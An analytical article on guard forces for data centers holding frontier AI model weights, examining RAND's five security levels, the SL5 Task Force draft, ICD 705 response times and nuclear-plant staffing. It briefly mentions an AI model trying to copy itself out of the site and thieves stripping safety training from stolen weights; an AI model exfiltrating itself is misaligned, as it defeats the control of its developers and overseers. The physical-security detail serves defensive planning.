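# Protective force levels proposed for facilities holding frontier model weights

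## What model weights are and who might try to steal them

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them, suitable computers and the right software can run the model. Frontier models, those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time, cost a great deal to train, and governments increasingly have uses for them. Several groups have therefore proposed how developers should protect the sites that hold the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, sets out the best-known proposal, a scale of five security levels. The lowest levels consist mostly of precautions that any careful company already takes. The highest add heavy guarding and strict control over who may go near the machines, and would probably require government help. How much of this protection is worthwhile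 depends first on what a thief would gain and who the thief is likely to be.

### What a copy is worth

A language model turns text into numbers and multiplies them by very large matrices, layer after layer. The entries in those matrices are the weights. Training adjusts them gradually until the model's output is good, and then they are stored on disk as ordinary files. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download in November 2026, gives an idea of the scale. Its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights). *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), on the Chinese technology site ITHome, puts the files at about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, or 1.4 terabytes if each weight is rounded to four bits.

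Weights are the product of everything that went into making a model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and reproducing such a model legitimately would also take chips, data and methods. A thief can skip nearly all of that but still needs two things. The first is computing power to run the model, which RAND priced in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The second is the architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which a thief might work out from the structure of the files anyway. The need for computing power excludes some people, since even the 1.4-terabyte version of Kimi K3.1 Pro is too big for practically any single consumer machine, but it would not hold up an intelligence service.

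A thief also escapes the developer's rules. When customers use a model over the internet, the developer can filter and monitor their use and close their accounts. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, an industry group that studies how developers could reach RAND's top security level. In *Security*, a talk to policy and safety researchers, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that whoever holds the weights can also strip out the safety training. The developer cannot get stolen weights back. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cited incidents at Meta and at the French company Mistral.

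### Where the copies are

A developer cannot simply lock the files in a vault, because the model has to read them every time it produces a word. RAND considered five settings in which weights need protection:

- the cluster of machines that trains the model
- the research environment, where staff modify and study trained models
- internal deployment, for the developer's own use
- public deployment, where data centers answer requests from customers
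- on-premises deployment, where another organization runs the model on its own machines

Each setting may include several buildings, and a thief needs only one copy of the weights. RAND pointed out that strong security everywhere else does not help if a less secure copy exists. In May 2025 Thiergart said that weights were still sometimes stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to move them back into data centers. An armed post at the main training site therefore adds little protection while another copy is kept in an ordinary office.

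### Size as a defense

In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorize several terabytes or read them out over the telephone. The files' size also makes it useful for defenders to measure how much data leaves a site. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, no attacker can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. If a site let out 10 gigabytes a day, files the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro's would take 560 days to leave, or 140 days in the four-bit version, even if the thief used the whole allowance.

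When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it adopted preliminary limits on the rate at which data can leave its systems. *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the company expects eventually to set these limits so low that even an attacker who had otherwise broken in would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed. But the model's legitimate answers must leave by the same route. Some experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for normal service. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* offers some support for the first view, because text compresses far better than weights, so a defender can tighten the limit without cutting customers off. The method still works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary, as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026)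 states in its draft rules for the top security level.

Weights can also be stolen physically, since a person can carry 5.6 terabytes on disk in a bag. Thiergart and colleagues propose that developers move large amounts of data between their most protected areas on encrypted physical media, because the network link would be too slow. The more strictly a site limits its outbound traffic, the more a thief has to gain from walking out with a drive, and the more it matters who checks people as they leave.

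Ideas and code lack this protection. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that the most valuable techniques and know-how behind AI progress are often compact. Participants in their workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they are a single model that will become outdated. A stolen training method doesn't provide a working model, but it can improve every later model for a thief with the chips and engineers to use it, so guarding weights protects only part of a developer's lead.

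### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on the capabilities they can use in an attack. It defined each security level, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker that level should stop.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget for the operation | What they start with | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
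| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing in place | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2: can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; for the insider, access to sensitive systems | SL3: can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
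| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other help from a state | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most such operations |

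The classes are cumulative, so an OC4 attacker can do everything an OC3 attacker can. The figures define the classes, and the names in the first column are only illustrations. Insiders share a class with criminal gangs because RAND judged that stopping either takes a similar investment, although the measures differ. The wording is more cautious at higher security levels. SL1 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but the most one can hope for at SL5 is a plausible claim to do so. RAND thought in 2024 that no one could reach SL5 yet.

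The thousand people in OC5 include hackers, recruiters of informants, specialists in physical entry and everyone who supports them, so the number is not the size of an armed assault. The figures cover the whole operation, from the first research on the target to the removal of the files. OC4's budget works out to $100,000 per person for the year, roughly what salaries alone might cost. The budgets also exclude tools and access that a state has already paid for and can reuse. Most of RAND's analysis of states assumes a foreign government that wants to steal the weights undetected. Of the 38 attack methods it lists, only two, an armed break-in and a military takeover, involve open force.

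The frequency of attacks matters as much as their strength. Under RAND's definition, the top cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. A developer with valuable weights should probably expect OC4 operations routinely. Whether it faces an OC5 operation depends on how badly some government wants the model.

Thiergart and colleagues add the model itself as a possible thief outside these classes, because it might try to copy itself out of the site. They treat it as a new kind of insider and leave specific measures for later drafts.

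### Why a state would want them now

One reason to steal a model is its skill at breaking into computers. In May 2025, Thiergart could still describe the use of an OpenAI model to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, as a new milestone. By autumn 2026, the research group Epoch AI was ranking models on an index of cyber capability. An October entry in its *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed models. By that measure, a government that stole the leading closed model would gain about half a year over what it could download for free.

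The argument for taking OC5 seriously depends on the possibility that the half-year gained from a billion-dollar operation could grow into a larger lead. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, whose models are worth more for the research they do inside the company than for what customers pay. If models speed up the development of better models, a small lead could grow quickly, and rival states would have strong reasons to take the model or stop its owner from using it. A good part of the case for the highest level of protection depends on this forecast, which has some backing from developers. OpenAI has said that it expects automated researchers by 2028.

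### Copying, tampering and destroying

An attacker can stop an owner from using a model without stealing anything, so theft is only one possible aim. RAND's 2024 report covers only theft. Thiergart and colleagues seek to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three standard goals of information security, each of which corresponds to a different kind of attack.

Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never learn that it has lost exclusive control of the model. Someone who copies the weights in person has to enter the facility, reach a machine and leave with the data.

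*Tampering* means changing the weights, the training data or the equipment so that the model performs badly or serves someone else's purposes. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide for developers, lists degraded performance and targeted attacks among the possible results of stealing or altering weights. Thiergart worried in particular about covert sabotage that takes effect gradually and might waste months of a developer's computing before anyone suspected it. A tamperer has to get in but doesn't have to take anything out, and the attack fails if somebody finds the change in time.

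*Destroying* the site, or enough of its power and cooling to shut it down, stops the operator from using the model and the hardware there but gives the attacker no copy. The attacker no longer needs to stay hidden once the attack begins, and may not need to enter the building.

These aims affect even how the building is constructed. Thiergart and colleagues base their physical rules on ICD 705, the US intelligence directive for rooms that hold the most sensitive secrets. Under their draft, the parts of the directive a site should follow depend on whether the owner fears only the theft of weights and keys or sabotage as well.

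### What a protective force does

A protective force is a group of trained guards, armed or unarmed, who control access to a site and deal with intruders. To control entry, they check identities, escort visitors, and search people and vehicles on the way in and, at sites with something to steal, on the way out. To detect intruders, they patrol, watch cameras and alarms, and decide whether an alarm is real. To respond, someone able to stop the intruder must arrive before the intruder has finished. The time between the alarm and that arrival is the response time.

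How much each guard function helps depends on the aim of the attack. If a thief is carrying a drive out in a bag, the exit search is the last chance to find it, and a late response may still succeed if it catches the thief on the premises. A technician with a valid badge who swaps a component sets off no alarm, so no response team is sent, and the facility has to rely on vetting, escorts and inspection. Guards have to stop an attacker with explosives before he reaches anything important, and an exit search is useless against him. Guards cannot see weights being copied out over a network.

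## What RAND's five security levels require of guards

RAND's benchmark for each security level lists the concrete measures that a system at that level should have as a minimum. Most concern software, networks and staff. The measures for guards cover controlling entry and finding intruders in some detail, but include very little on stopping people who enter by force.

### The guard measures, level by level

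A developer can reach the two lowest levels without hiring any guards for its machines. At SL1, it keeps the weights mainly with an ordinary cloud provider, whose data centers have guards and other measures to keep strangers away from the servers. Other copies may be stored elsewhere, even on a laptop. At SL2, all copies must stay on servers in guarded data centers that only authorized people may enter, and staff restrict and log visits. A standard cloud provider's data center meets RAND's guarding requirement. The developer's offices also need cameras, alarms and guards at SL2, but the landlord can provide them.

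SL3 is the first level with rules about the layout of the building. Every path from a public space to the machines must pass through at least two locked entries or manned checkpoints at all times. Since locked entries are enough, an SL3 site could in principle leave its doors unstaffed overnight. Someone must still sweep the premises for intruders, for example every hour, and search them thoroughly for planted devices, for example every month. Testers also try to get into the building to test these measures.

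The developer must run this protection itself or hire a high-end security firm, and may not leave it to the building's owner. Yet RAND still allows cloud storage at SL3, even though the cloud company may well own the building and employ the guards. The benchmark doesn't resolve this tension.

At SL4, people and digital systems guard every access route at all times, so that no one or two people can reach the weights without further approval. The rule covers pairs because guards are insiders too, and a bribed guard and a bribed technician should not be able to let each other in. Staff record every entry in both a visitors' book and the security system's logs, and nobody may bring a phone, laptop or memory stick near the machines. A red team (people hired to attack a site as a real adversary would) tests the building as well as the software, and must have a record of dealing with capable foreign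 intelligence services. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet SL4's rules for isolating the weights, which require at least a separate room for the developer's hardware.

RAND specifies weapons only at SL5, where "multiple armed guards" and digital systems secure the protected areas at all times. Even authorized people may not be alone with the system. Inspectors regularly check every device in the isolated network (weekly, for example) for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables. Senior officials and people who handle sensitive material also get physical protection outside work, such as bodyguards, and counterintelligence support to make them harder to threaten or extort.

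| Level | Guarding the machines | Sweeps, inspections and tests | Offices and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | A cloud provider's ordinary guarded data center | None specific to the building | None |
| SL2 | A guarded data center, open only to authorized people; a visitor log | None specific to the building | Office guards, cameras and alarms |
| SL3 | Two locked entries or manned checkpoints on every path from public space | Sweeps for intruders (e.g. hourly) and for devices (e.g. monthly); attempts by testers to get in | As at SL2 |
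| SL4 | People and digital systems on every route at all times; further approval even for two people together | Mock intrusions by a red team used to intelligence services | Unauthorized devices banned near the network |
| SL5 | Multiple armed guards and digital systems at all times | Close inspection of devices (e.g. weekly) | Bodyguards for senior officials and people handling sensitive material |

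Exit searches are important for preventing the theft of a drive, but they are not listed separately among these physical measures. The closest measure is in the SL3 rules on access to the weights, where one option lets engineers work freely on an isolated computer if security keeps storage devices from entering or leaving the room. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended the framework from weights to research ideas, explicitly list exit screening from secure workspaces at their fourth level. They also add perimeter alarms and tamper protection for server racks.

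The benchmark also does not specify how large an area the guards must protect. RAND allows the protected zone to be a single machine or a whole data center, so "multiple armed guards" could mean two people outside a server room or a force spread around a large campus. A developer may also protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its research ideas at level 2, which would mean heavy guarding at the data center and ordinary security at the office.

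### How RAND decided where a measure belongs

RAND began with its list of 38 attacks. With the help of the experts it interviewed, it scored how likely each class of attacker would be to carry out each attack successfully. The scores run from 1 to 5:

- 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent
- 2 means 20 to 40 percent
- 3 means 40 to 60 percent
- 4 means 60 to 80 percent
- 5 means more than 80 percent

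The rule then places a measure at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for the attack the measure should stop. RAND applied the rule flexibly. It also considered how measures work together and how many layers of defense a site needs, and revised the lists over several rounds of expert comment.

The two attacks that involve open force received these scores:

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Level at which the rule brings in measures |
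|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

Each of these scores reflects whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk of doing so. A low score can therefore mean that the attacker couldn't carry out the attack or that it wouldn't want to. An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker get the weights, even if further steps are needed.

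The scores also assume a victim at SL1, an average technology company with ordinary protection, so the 4 for armed break-ins by OC5 attackers is an estimate for an ordinary guarded data center. It doesn't measure how far the guards at SL4 or SL5 would reduce the risk, and RAND published no second set of scores for better-protected sites. In the later work on research ideas, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked their experts to judge both how capable the attackers were and how strong the defenses were, and used the gaps to find levels that were too weak or too strong. A similar exercise for guards and armed intruders would be useful.

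The cut-off at 1 is fairly generous to the attacker. The lowest band runs from zero to 20 percent, so the rule treats a one-in-six chance of success the same as an impossibility. Repeated attempts make this worse, as RAND acknowledged, because each score covers only a single operation. If an armed break-in by an OC4 attacker had a 30 percent chance of success, the middle of its band, at least one of two independent attempts would succeed about half the time (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). In practice the attempts would not be independent, since the owner of a raided building would presumably add guards before the second.

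### Armed break-in

In an armed break-in, trained intruders enter a building ready to incapacitate guards or use violence if they have to, though they may still hope to go unnoticed. RAND considered this much more costly than an ordinary intrusion, and riskier for whoever orders it. The intruders need training and resources, which makes them easier to trace to their sponsor. The sponsor badly wants to avoid their arrest, so a confrontation can escalate quickly. A site with armed guards should probably expect such intruders to fight rather than surrender.

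According to RAND, if a building is easy to enter, a capable attacker can anonymously hire local criminals to do it at almost no risk to itself. The locked doors and checkpoints at SL3 can't keep out a determined team of professionals. Much of their value may be that they could force a state to send its own people, whom investigators could link to it.

RAND's example is a robbery reported in 2007. Attackers broke into a Chicago data center, incapacitated the guard and stole server equipment worth thousands of dollars. It was the fourth break-in there in two years.

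This is a fairly weak example of a state stealing secrets, since nothing in the account suggests that a government backed the robbers, but it is a good example of what one guard can do against several robbers. It can be reconciled with the score of 1 for OC3, the class that includes criminal syndicates and well-resourced terrorist organizations, because that score allows for a success rate of up to 20 percent and a single case is little evidence of the rate. Robbers who take whatever servers they can reach also may not get any closer to a model, since even an SL1 developer encrypts its weights and the robbers would need the right machines. The robbery does show that getting past a guard at a data center does not take an intelligence service. It also counts against the assumption that owners always learn from the first break-in.

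### Military takeover

In a military takeover, soldiers seize the whole facility. They can overcome physical barriers much more easily than burglars can, and once they control the building, they can carry out more complex work there. RAND thought only states and exceptionally large criminal organizations could do this, but that they would not find it very difficult because they train people to attack much harder targets. They would most likely face serious retaliation afterwards.

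This explains the low score of 2 for OC5. It must mostly reflect doubt about whether a government would order the attack, since nobody supposes that the armed forces of a leading power would fail to capture an ordinary data center 60 to 80 percent of the time. Guards can reduce an attacker's chances once it arrives, but its willingness to attack depends more on what the model is worth and how the victim's government would respond.

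It also means the score can go out of date without any change in weapons or buildings. RAND said its scores described feasibility in 2024, and expected that foreign military attacks might begin if particular models gained strategic importance. Governments now have more reason to want the leading models, so a new estimate would probably be higher, though fear of retaliation could still keep it low. The July 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still lists both armed break-in and military takeover as possible attacks.

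RAND gave two precedents. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the military sent armed soldiers into data centers across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. In Ukraine, foreign forces attacked a nuclear power plant. The Myanmar case is the closer match because the targets were data centers, but the soldiers belonged to the country's own army, against which a private guard force would be little defense. RAND also warned that developers will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets.

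### What the rule calls for and what the benchmarks contain

By the rule, measures against an armed break-in should enter at SL4. Yet the guards at SL4 do not have to carry weapons.

This may not be a contradiction if the rule sets the level for the first measure against an attack, and stronger measures follow at higher levels. RAND treated extortion this way. It judged that OC3 attackers could already use extortion, so SL3 includes screening and training for employees, but bodyguards are added only at SL5. On this reading, the round-the-clock guard on every route at SL4 is the first measure against an armed break-in, and armed guards follow at SL5, where the attackers' score rises from 2 to 4. An unarmed guard can at least see the intruders and raise the alarm, but how much that helps depends on who responds and how soon, and the SL4 benchmark specifies neither.

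Military takeover is harder to explain in this way. It is the only one of the 38 attacks that scores 1 for OC4 and more than 1 for OC5, so it is the only one the rule introduces at SL5. Anything else new at that level must come from the other considerations, such as the need to strengthen earlier measures. If the rule determined the measures, SL5 would include one aimed at soldiers. RAND did not match its measures to the attacks they should stop, but the obvious candidate is "multiple armed guards". The benchmark does not specify the number of guards, their weapons, their response time or any role for soldiers, so two people with pistols would satisfy it. To keep even two on duty at all times, a site needs nine employees working 40 hours a week, before allowing for leave or sickness. That is a real expense for a small site, but nobody would expect nine guards to hold a building against an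 army.

A better candidate may be a piece of hardware. For models in use, RAND proposed storing the weights in sealed, tamperproof devices that can run the model but can't output the weights. Soldiers who captured a building full of these devices would not automatically have a file they could copy. The proposal has three limits, however:

- RAND knew of no existing device of this kind in 2024.
- Such devices do not prevent misuse of the normal interface, so captors who got hold of working ones might still be able to run the model on them.
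- RAND expected developers to train their models in an isolated network outside these devices, which would leave the training site more dependent on its guards.

The gap probably exists because RAND set out to list what AI companies themselves can do and left government action outside its scope. No company can raise a force to fight a foreign army. The definition of SL5 also allows the gap, since it covers only "most" top-priority operations. A site with no defense against military takeover could still meet the definition, as long as the most capable states usually chose other methods.

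### A benchmark for comparison

A reasonable reply is that all this asks too much of the benchmarks. RAND says they should help a security team judge whether its protection falls short of what experts would expect, and that the team should adapt them to its own site. It also says plainly that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise say that nobody should use their own levels as a compliance checklist.

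This is a convincing defense of leaving out a fixed number of guards. The right number depends on how many entrances a site has, how large it is and how far away the police are, so a number that suited one data center would be too many for another and too few for a third.

This argument is less convincing as a defense of leaving out everything else. The same benchmarks give many figures for information security. At SL3, no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. The SL4 security team should have about 100 people, at least ten of them with direct experience of capable state attackers. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network. These figures are also only for comparison, and a developer can depart from any of them, but it can at least see how far it has departed. A developer with four armed guards at its gate can't tell from the SL5 benchmark whether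 experts would find that adequate. RAND could have described what the guards should achieve, for example how large a group of intruders they should be able to stop and for how long, without specifying the number of guards.

Two other SL5 requirements partly fill the gap. The first is protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. RAND referred readers to the technical specifications for ICD 705 and advised them to consult the relevant government bodies for the full requirements. Those sources may provide some of the missing detail on guards, but the rules were written for secrets in general, and defending a large data center is different from defending a room full of documents.

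The other requirement is eight independent layers of security, up from four at SL4 and two at SL3. Each layer should hold even if all the others have failed, and reviewers should test each one separately. If the guard force counts as a layer, it would have to stop intruders by itself, with every lock, camera and alarm already defeated. That would take a much stronger force than "multiple armed guards" suggests. But RAND did not specify which measures count as layers, and a developer could probably find eight without including its guards.

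### How far the experts agreed

RAND interviewed 32 experts, and their views diverged more as the levels rose. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. At SL3, some wanted the level slightly higher or lower, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures. They disagreed much more deeply over SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every attacker, and others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

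Neither extreme supports paying for armed guards to stop OC5 attackers. If SL3 is enough, two locked doors and an hourly sweep will do. If nothing can hinder an OC5 operation, armed guards might still help against weaker attackers, but not against OC5. The case for SL5's guards depends on a middle view, that the most capable states can get past SL3 but can still be stopped. That view seems the most plausible, and RAND roughly based its levels on it, but the interviews do not establish it.

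The experts argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures they expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Armed guards at the perimeter may be easier to accept than a ban on phones or a rule against working alone, because guards cost money but barely change how researchers work. RAND did not report the experts' views on guards separately, so this is only a guess. It did report that the experts agreed more readily on which measures belonged at each level than on which ones contributed most to security. An armed guard force could therefore have made the SL5 list even if few of the experts thought it especially important.

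The scores for armed break-in and military takeover deserve similar caution. Opinions varied widely on attacks that involve physical access, and they varied more for OC4 and OC5 than for weaker attackers. All three scores above 1 in the table on force are for physical attacks by OC4 or OC5 attackers. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and the published figures are rough summaries of opinion rather than averages, with no indication of the spread. The panel also leaned toward information security. It included government information security specialists, security and other senior staff from AI companies, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats, but RAND listed no group whose expertise was guarding buildings. Some members may still have had that experience, and the experts were probably right that armed attacks are beyond most attackers. It is less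 certain whether the true figure for an armed break-in by an OC4 attacker is 15 percent or 35 percent, and under the rule that difference decides whether SL4 needs any measures against it.

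## How fast and how large an armed response would have to be

Guards reduce the odds of an armed break-in only if they can reach the intruders in time and stop them. RAND's "multiple armed guards" does not specify how quickly guards must arrive or how many are needed. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard includes response times, taken from US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, but no number of guards. The nearest official figure comes from nuclear power plants.

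### The timing rule

Locks, walls and fences only delay determined intruders. Responders can stop an intrusion only if the delay remaining after detection exceeds the response time, which includes the minutes someone spends deciding whether the alarm is real.

If a response team takes five minutes to arrive, intruders who still have four minutes of barriers and work ahead of them when the alarm sounds will finish a minute before it gets there. If they have seven minutes left, the team will arrive two minutes before they finish.

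How long responders have depends on where the first sensor is. Suppose intruders need seven minutes to get through a building's barriers and do what they came to do. If there is a sensor on the outermost barrier, responders have all seven minutes. If the first sensor is on an inner door that takes three minutes to reach, they have four. Moving the sensor outward gains as much time as adding barriers that take three more minutes to get through, and probably costs less. If intruders never set off an alarm, they have as long as they need to get through any barrier.

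Responders can arrive in time and still lose the fight. The US rules for reactors, in eCFR's *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, require each plant to be able to "detect, assess, interdict, and neutralize" attackers. Interdicting attackers means blocking them in time, and neutralizing them means defeating them.

A site's chance of stopping an attack is the product of its chances of success at each step. If it detects 90 percent of intrusions, its team reaches 90 percent of those in time, and the team wins half of its fights, the site stops about 41 percent of attacks (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5). Perfect sensors would raise that only to 45 percent, while a team that won three fights in four would raise it to 61 percent. These figures are invented, but a site with good alarms and two lightly armed guards may well be in this position.

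### What the SL5 Standard asks of the building

Thiergart and colleagues want protection in layers, which ICD 705 calls security in depth. To give responders more time, fences, building access controls and controlled areas should reveal intruders before they reach a "Red Zone", the hardened area around every machine with network access to the protected models and secrets.

The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter and leave through vestibules, small spaces between two interlocking doors, with sensors to detect anyone who slips in behind an authorized person. At least two authorized people must be present at all times, and anyone below the top tier of the Task Force's vetting scheme needs a constant escort. Alarms cover every entry point, and motion sensors cover the space inside. Much of the construction,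 such as soundproofing and shielding against stray radio signals, is meant to prevent eavesdropping and would do little to delay an intruder.

The draft allows five minutes to respond to an alarm in "open storage" and 15 minutes in "closed storage". Storage is open if someone in the room could reach protected material that is outside its containers. It is closed if staff lock everything in government-approved containers whenever the room is empty.

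The draft is stricter than the rule it cites, which comes from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020), the detailed rules under ICD 705. These allow 15 minutes for open storage in the United States as well, provided the site has security in depth. Thiergart and colleagues require security in depth everywhere, so every US site that met their draft could take 15 minutes under the original rule. They may have meant to be stricter, or they may have just shortened the rule. The difference matters when planning a guard force, because a site might manage 15 minutes with outside help but would probably need its own people on the premises to manage five.

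| How the site keeps its secrets | Suggested walls | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| US, closed storage | Three layers of plasterboard | 15 minutes |
| US, open storage with security in depth | Three layers of plasterboard | 15 minutes |
| US, open storage without security in depth | Plasterboard with steel mesh or plywood | 5 minutes |
| Abroad, closed storage | Enough to resist forced entry for five minutes | 15 minutes |
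| Abroad, open storage | Enough to resist forced entry for five minutes; an approved vault in the riskiest buildings | 5 minutes |
| Abroad, staffed around the clock | Plasterboard, with mesh or plywood in the riskiest buildings | 5 minutes |

(The rows for sites abroad leave out embassies, which have their own rules.)

Some of these combinations fit the timing rule badly. A US site with security in depth is allowed a longer response time and a weaker wall, and a fence with a controlled gate is enough to qualify. A fence and three layers of plasterboard seem very unlikely to delay intruders for 15 minutes. Open storage abroad comes closer, since the wall lasts five minutes and the response takes five, but responders would arrive just as the intruders got through. They would be in time only if the intruders also needed time inside. For closed storage abroad, the locked container has to delay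 intruders for the remaining ten minutes.

The likely explanation is that ICD 705 was written to counter spies rather than raiders. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center lists the directive's aims as protecting against stray signals and accidental observation or disclosure, and detecting unauthorized entry. Detecting a spy is useful even if the spy gets away, because the owner learns that a secret is out and can often limit the damage. Detection is less useful to a developer, who can't recall stolen weights or make them useless. A company that follows ICD 705 closely should find out about most burglars, but it shouldn't assume that the building will delay raiders until help arrives.

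### Which category running servers fall into

The two storage categories suit papers that staff can lock in a safe at night, not servers, so deciding which one covers a running AI model takes some inference. Open storage seems the better fit because the servers run day and night with the weights in memory and can't be put in a safe. On that reading, the draft requires a five-minute response.

Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that decrypt the weights only inside the processor, but they point out that today's chips fall short and that the makers' own security claims exclude physical attacks. A chip that worked as they propose could arguably count as the safe, and might protect the weights better than a steel cabinet would. A locked or shielded server rack also falls short, because nothing in the draft makes it equivalent to an approved container.

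A company could still rule that its own chips count as safes, which would triple the time its guards have to respond. Under ICD 705, the official who approves a site may accept an unusual measure if it protects at least as well as the standard one. In the SL5 draft, that official is the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this kind of self-approval gives any real assurance.

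ICD 705 also has a category for rooms where people work around the clock, which describes many data halls at least as well as open storage does. The category's response time abroad is five minutes, the same as for open storage.

Alarms give less protection in a room that is always occupied, though, because under ICD 705 staff switch the system on when the last person leaves. While people are working, authorized staff can enter without setting off an alarm, although emergency exits stay alarmed. People in a busy hall would have to notice an intruder themselves and would need a way to call for help. The rules for sites abroad recommend a duress alarm for this, and require one for round-the-clock work in the riskiest buildings.

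### Who has to turn up

Under the alarm response rules in ICD 705, a "response force" safeguards the room, as far as a written support agreement permits, until someone cleared for the secrets inside takes over. The agreement suggests that the responders can come from outside, perhaps from the police or a security company. A site can use a dedicated response force on the compound to achieve security in depth, but it can choose another method. The alarm response rules don't require weapons or a minimum number of people, so one unarmed guard who reaches the door within five minutes meets the time limit.

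That guard may then have a long wait, because the cleared person normally has up to 60 minutes to arrive, inspect the room, look for the cause of the alarm and reset the system. Waiting is sensible for a room full of documents, since guards without clearance shouldn't walk among them. But if the responders think their job is to hold the door, intruders could have most of an hour with the machines. Holding the door would trap a thief, but it wouldn't stop a saboteur from damaging the machines during that time.

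The SL5 draft could have the same problem, because its rule on unescorted entry to Red Zones has no exception for a team answering an alarm. Reactor owners, however, must design their access controls to let emergency personnel in promptly. A developer could vet its whole response team to the top tier, but recruiting the team would then take longer.

Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the size of the guard force, either in their physical protection controls or in their list of open questions. The controls do not require armed guards, and they mention guards only in a passage from NIST, the US standards agency, which says that guards might operate the vestibule doors. The open questions about buildings concern matters such as shielding, shared power and cooling, and whether the weights need a separate rack, room or building.

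The gap is understandable because this first draft mainly covers what takes years to prepare, and a company can hire guards much faster than it can construct a building. Later versions will also include more of the existing government rules. But the Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Developers would have to find, vet and train any guards they don't already have in that time, so a rough estimate of how many a site needs would help.

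### How many people a post takes

Staffing one post around the clock for a year takes 8,760 hours of work. Assuming a guard works about 1,800 hours a year after leave, sickness and training, one post needs about 4.9 guards and ten posts need about 49.

The response time limit affects how many posts a site needs. If it takes a minute to judge an alarm and another for the team to get moving, a five-minute limit leaves three minutes for travel. At 10 kilometers an hour, a decent pace for people carrying equipment, the team can cover 500 meters, or less if locked doors are in the way. A larger campus needs vehicles or a second team, and a second team of ten brings the total to about 97 people. With a 15-minute limit, a single team could cover more than two kilometers on foot.

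The SL5 draft also allows one protected network to span several sites, including city offices, but every site must meet all the requirements. Three sites with ten posts each would need about 146 guards. A small office would have fewer posts, but if it has access to the network, it still needs a responder who can arrive within five minutes. A developer might find it easier to keep the office off the network.

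Finding enough suitable guards near a remote data center may be harder than paying for them. At an assumed $150,000 a year for each guard, including equipment and training, 49 guards would cost about $7.4 million a year, or about a tenth of the reported cost of training GPT-4.

### The minimum at nuclear plants

Under the US regulations in force in July 2026, a nuclear power plant must have at least ten armed responders available at all times. They must be inside the protected area and can't have other duties that might interfere with their response. Each plant's owner must work out how many responders its defense needs, which may be more than ten, and write the number into its security plan.

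Besides the responders, the eCFR text requires a leader on site at all times and an operator in each of two alarm stations. Another person, in a bullet-resistant position, controls the last checkpoint before the protected area. If these are all separate people, a plant has 14 posts to fill, which takes about 68 employees on the same assumption about working hours. This excludes patrols, searches at the gate and any armed officers who back up the responders.

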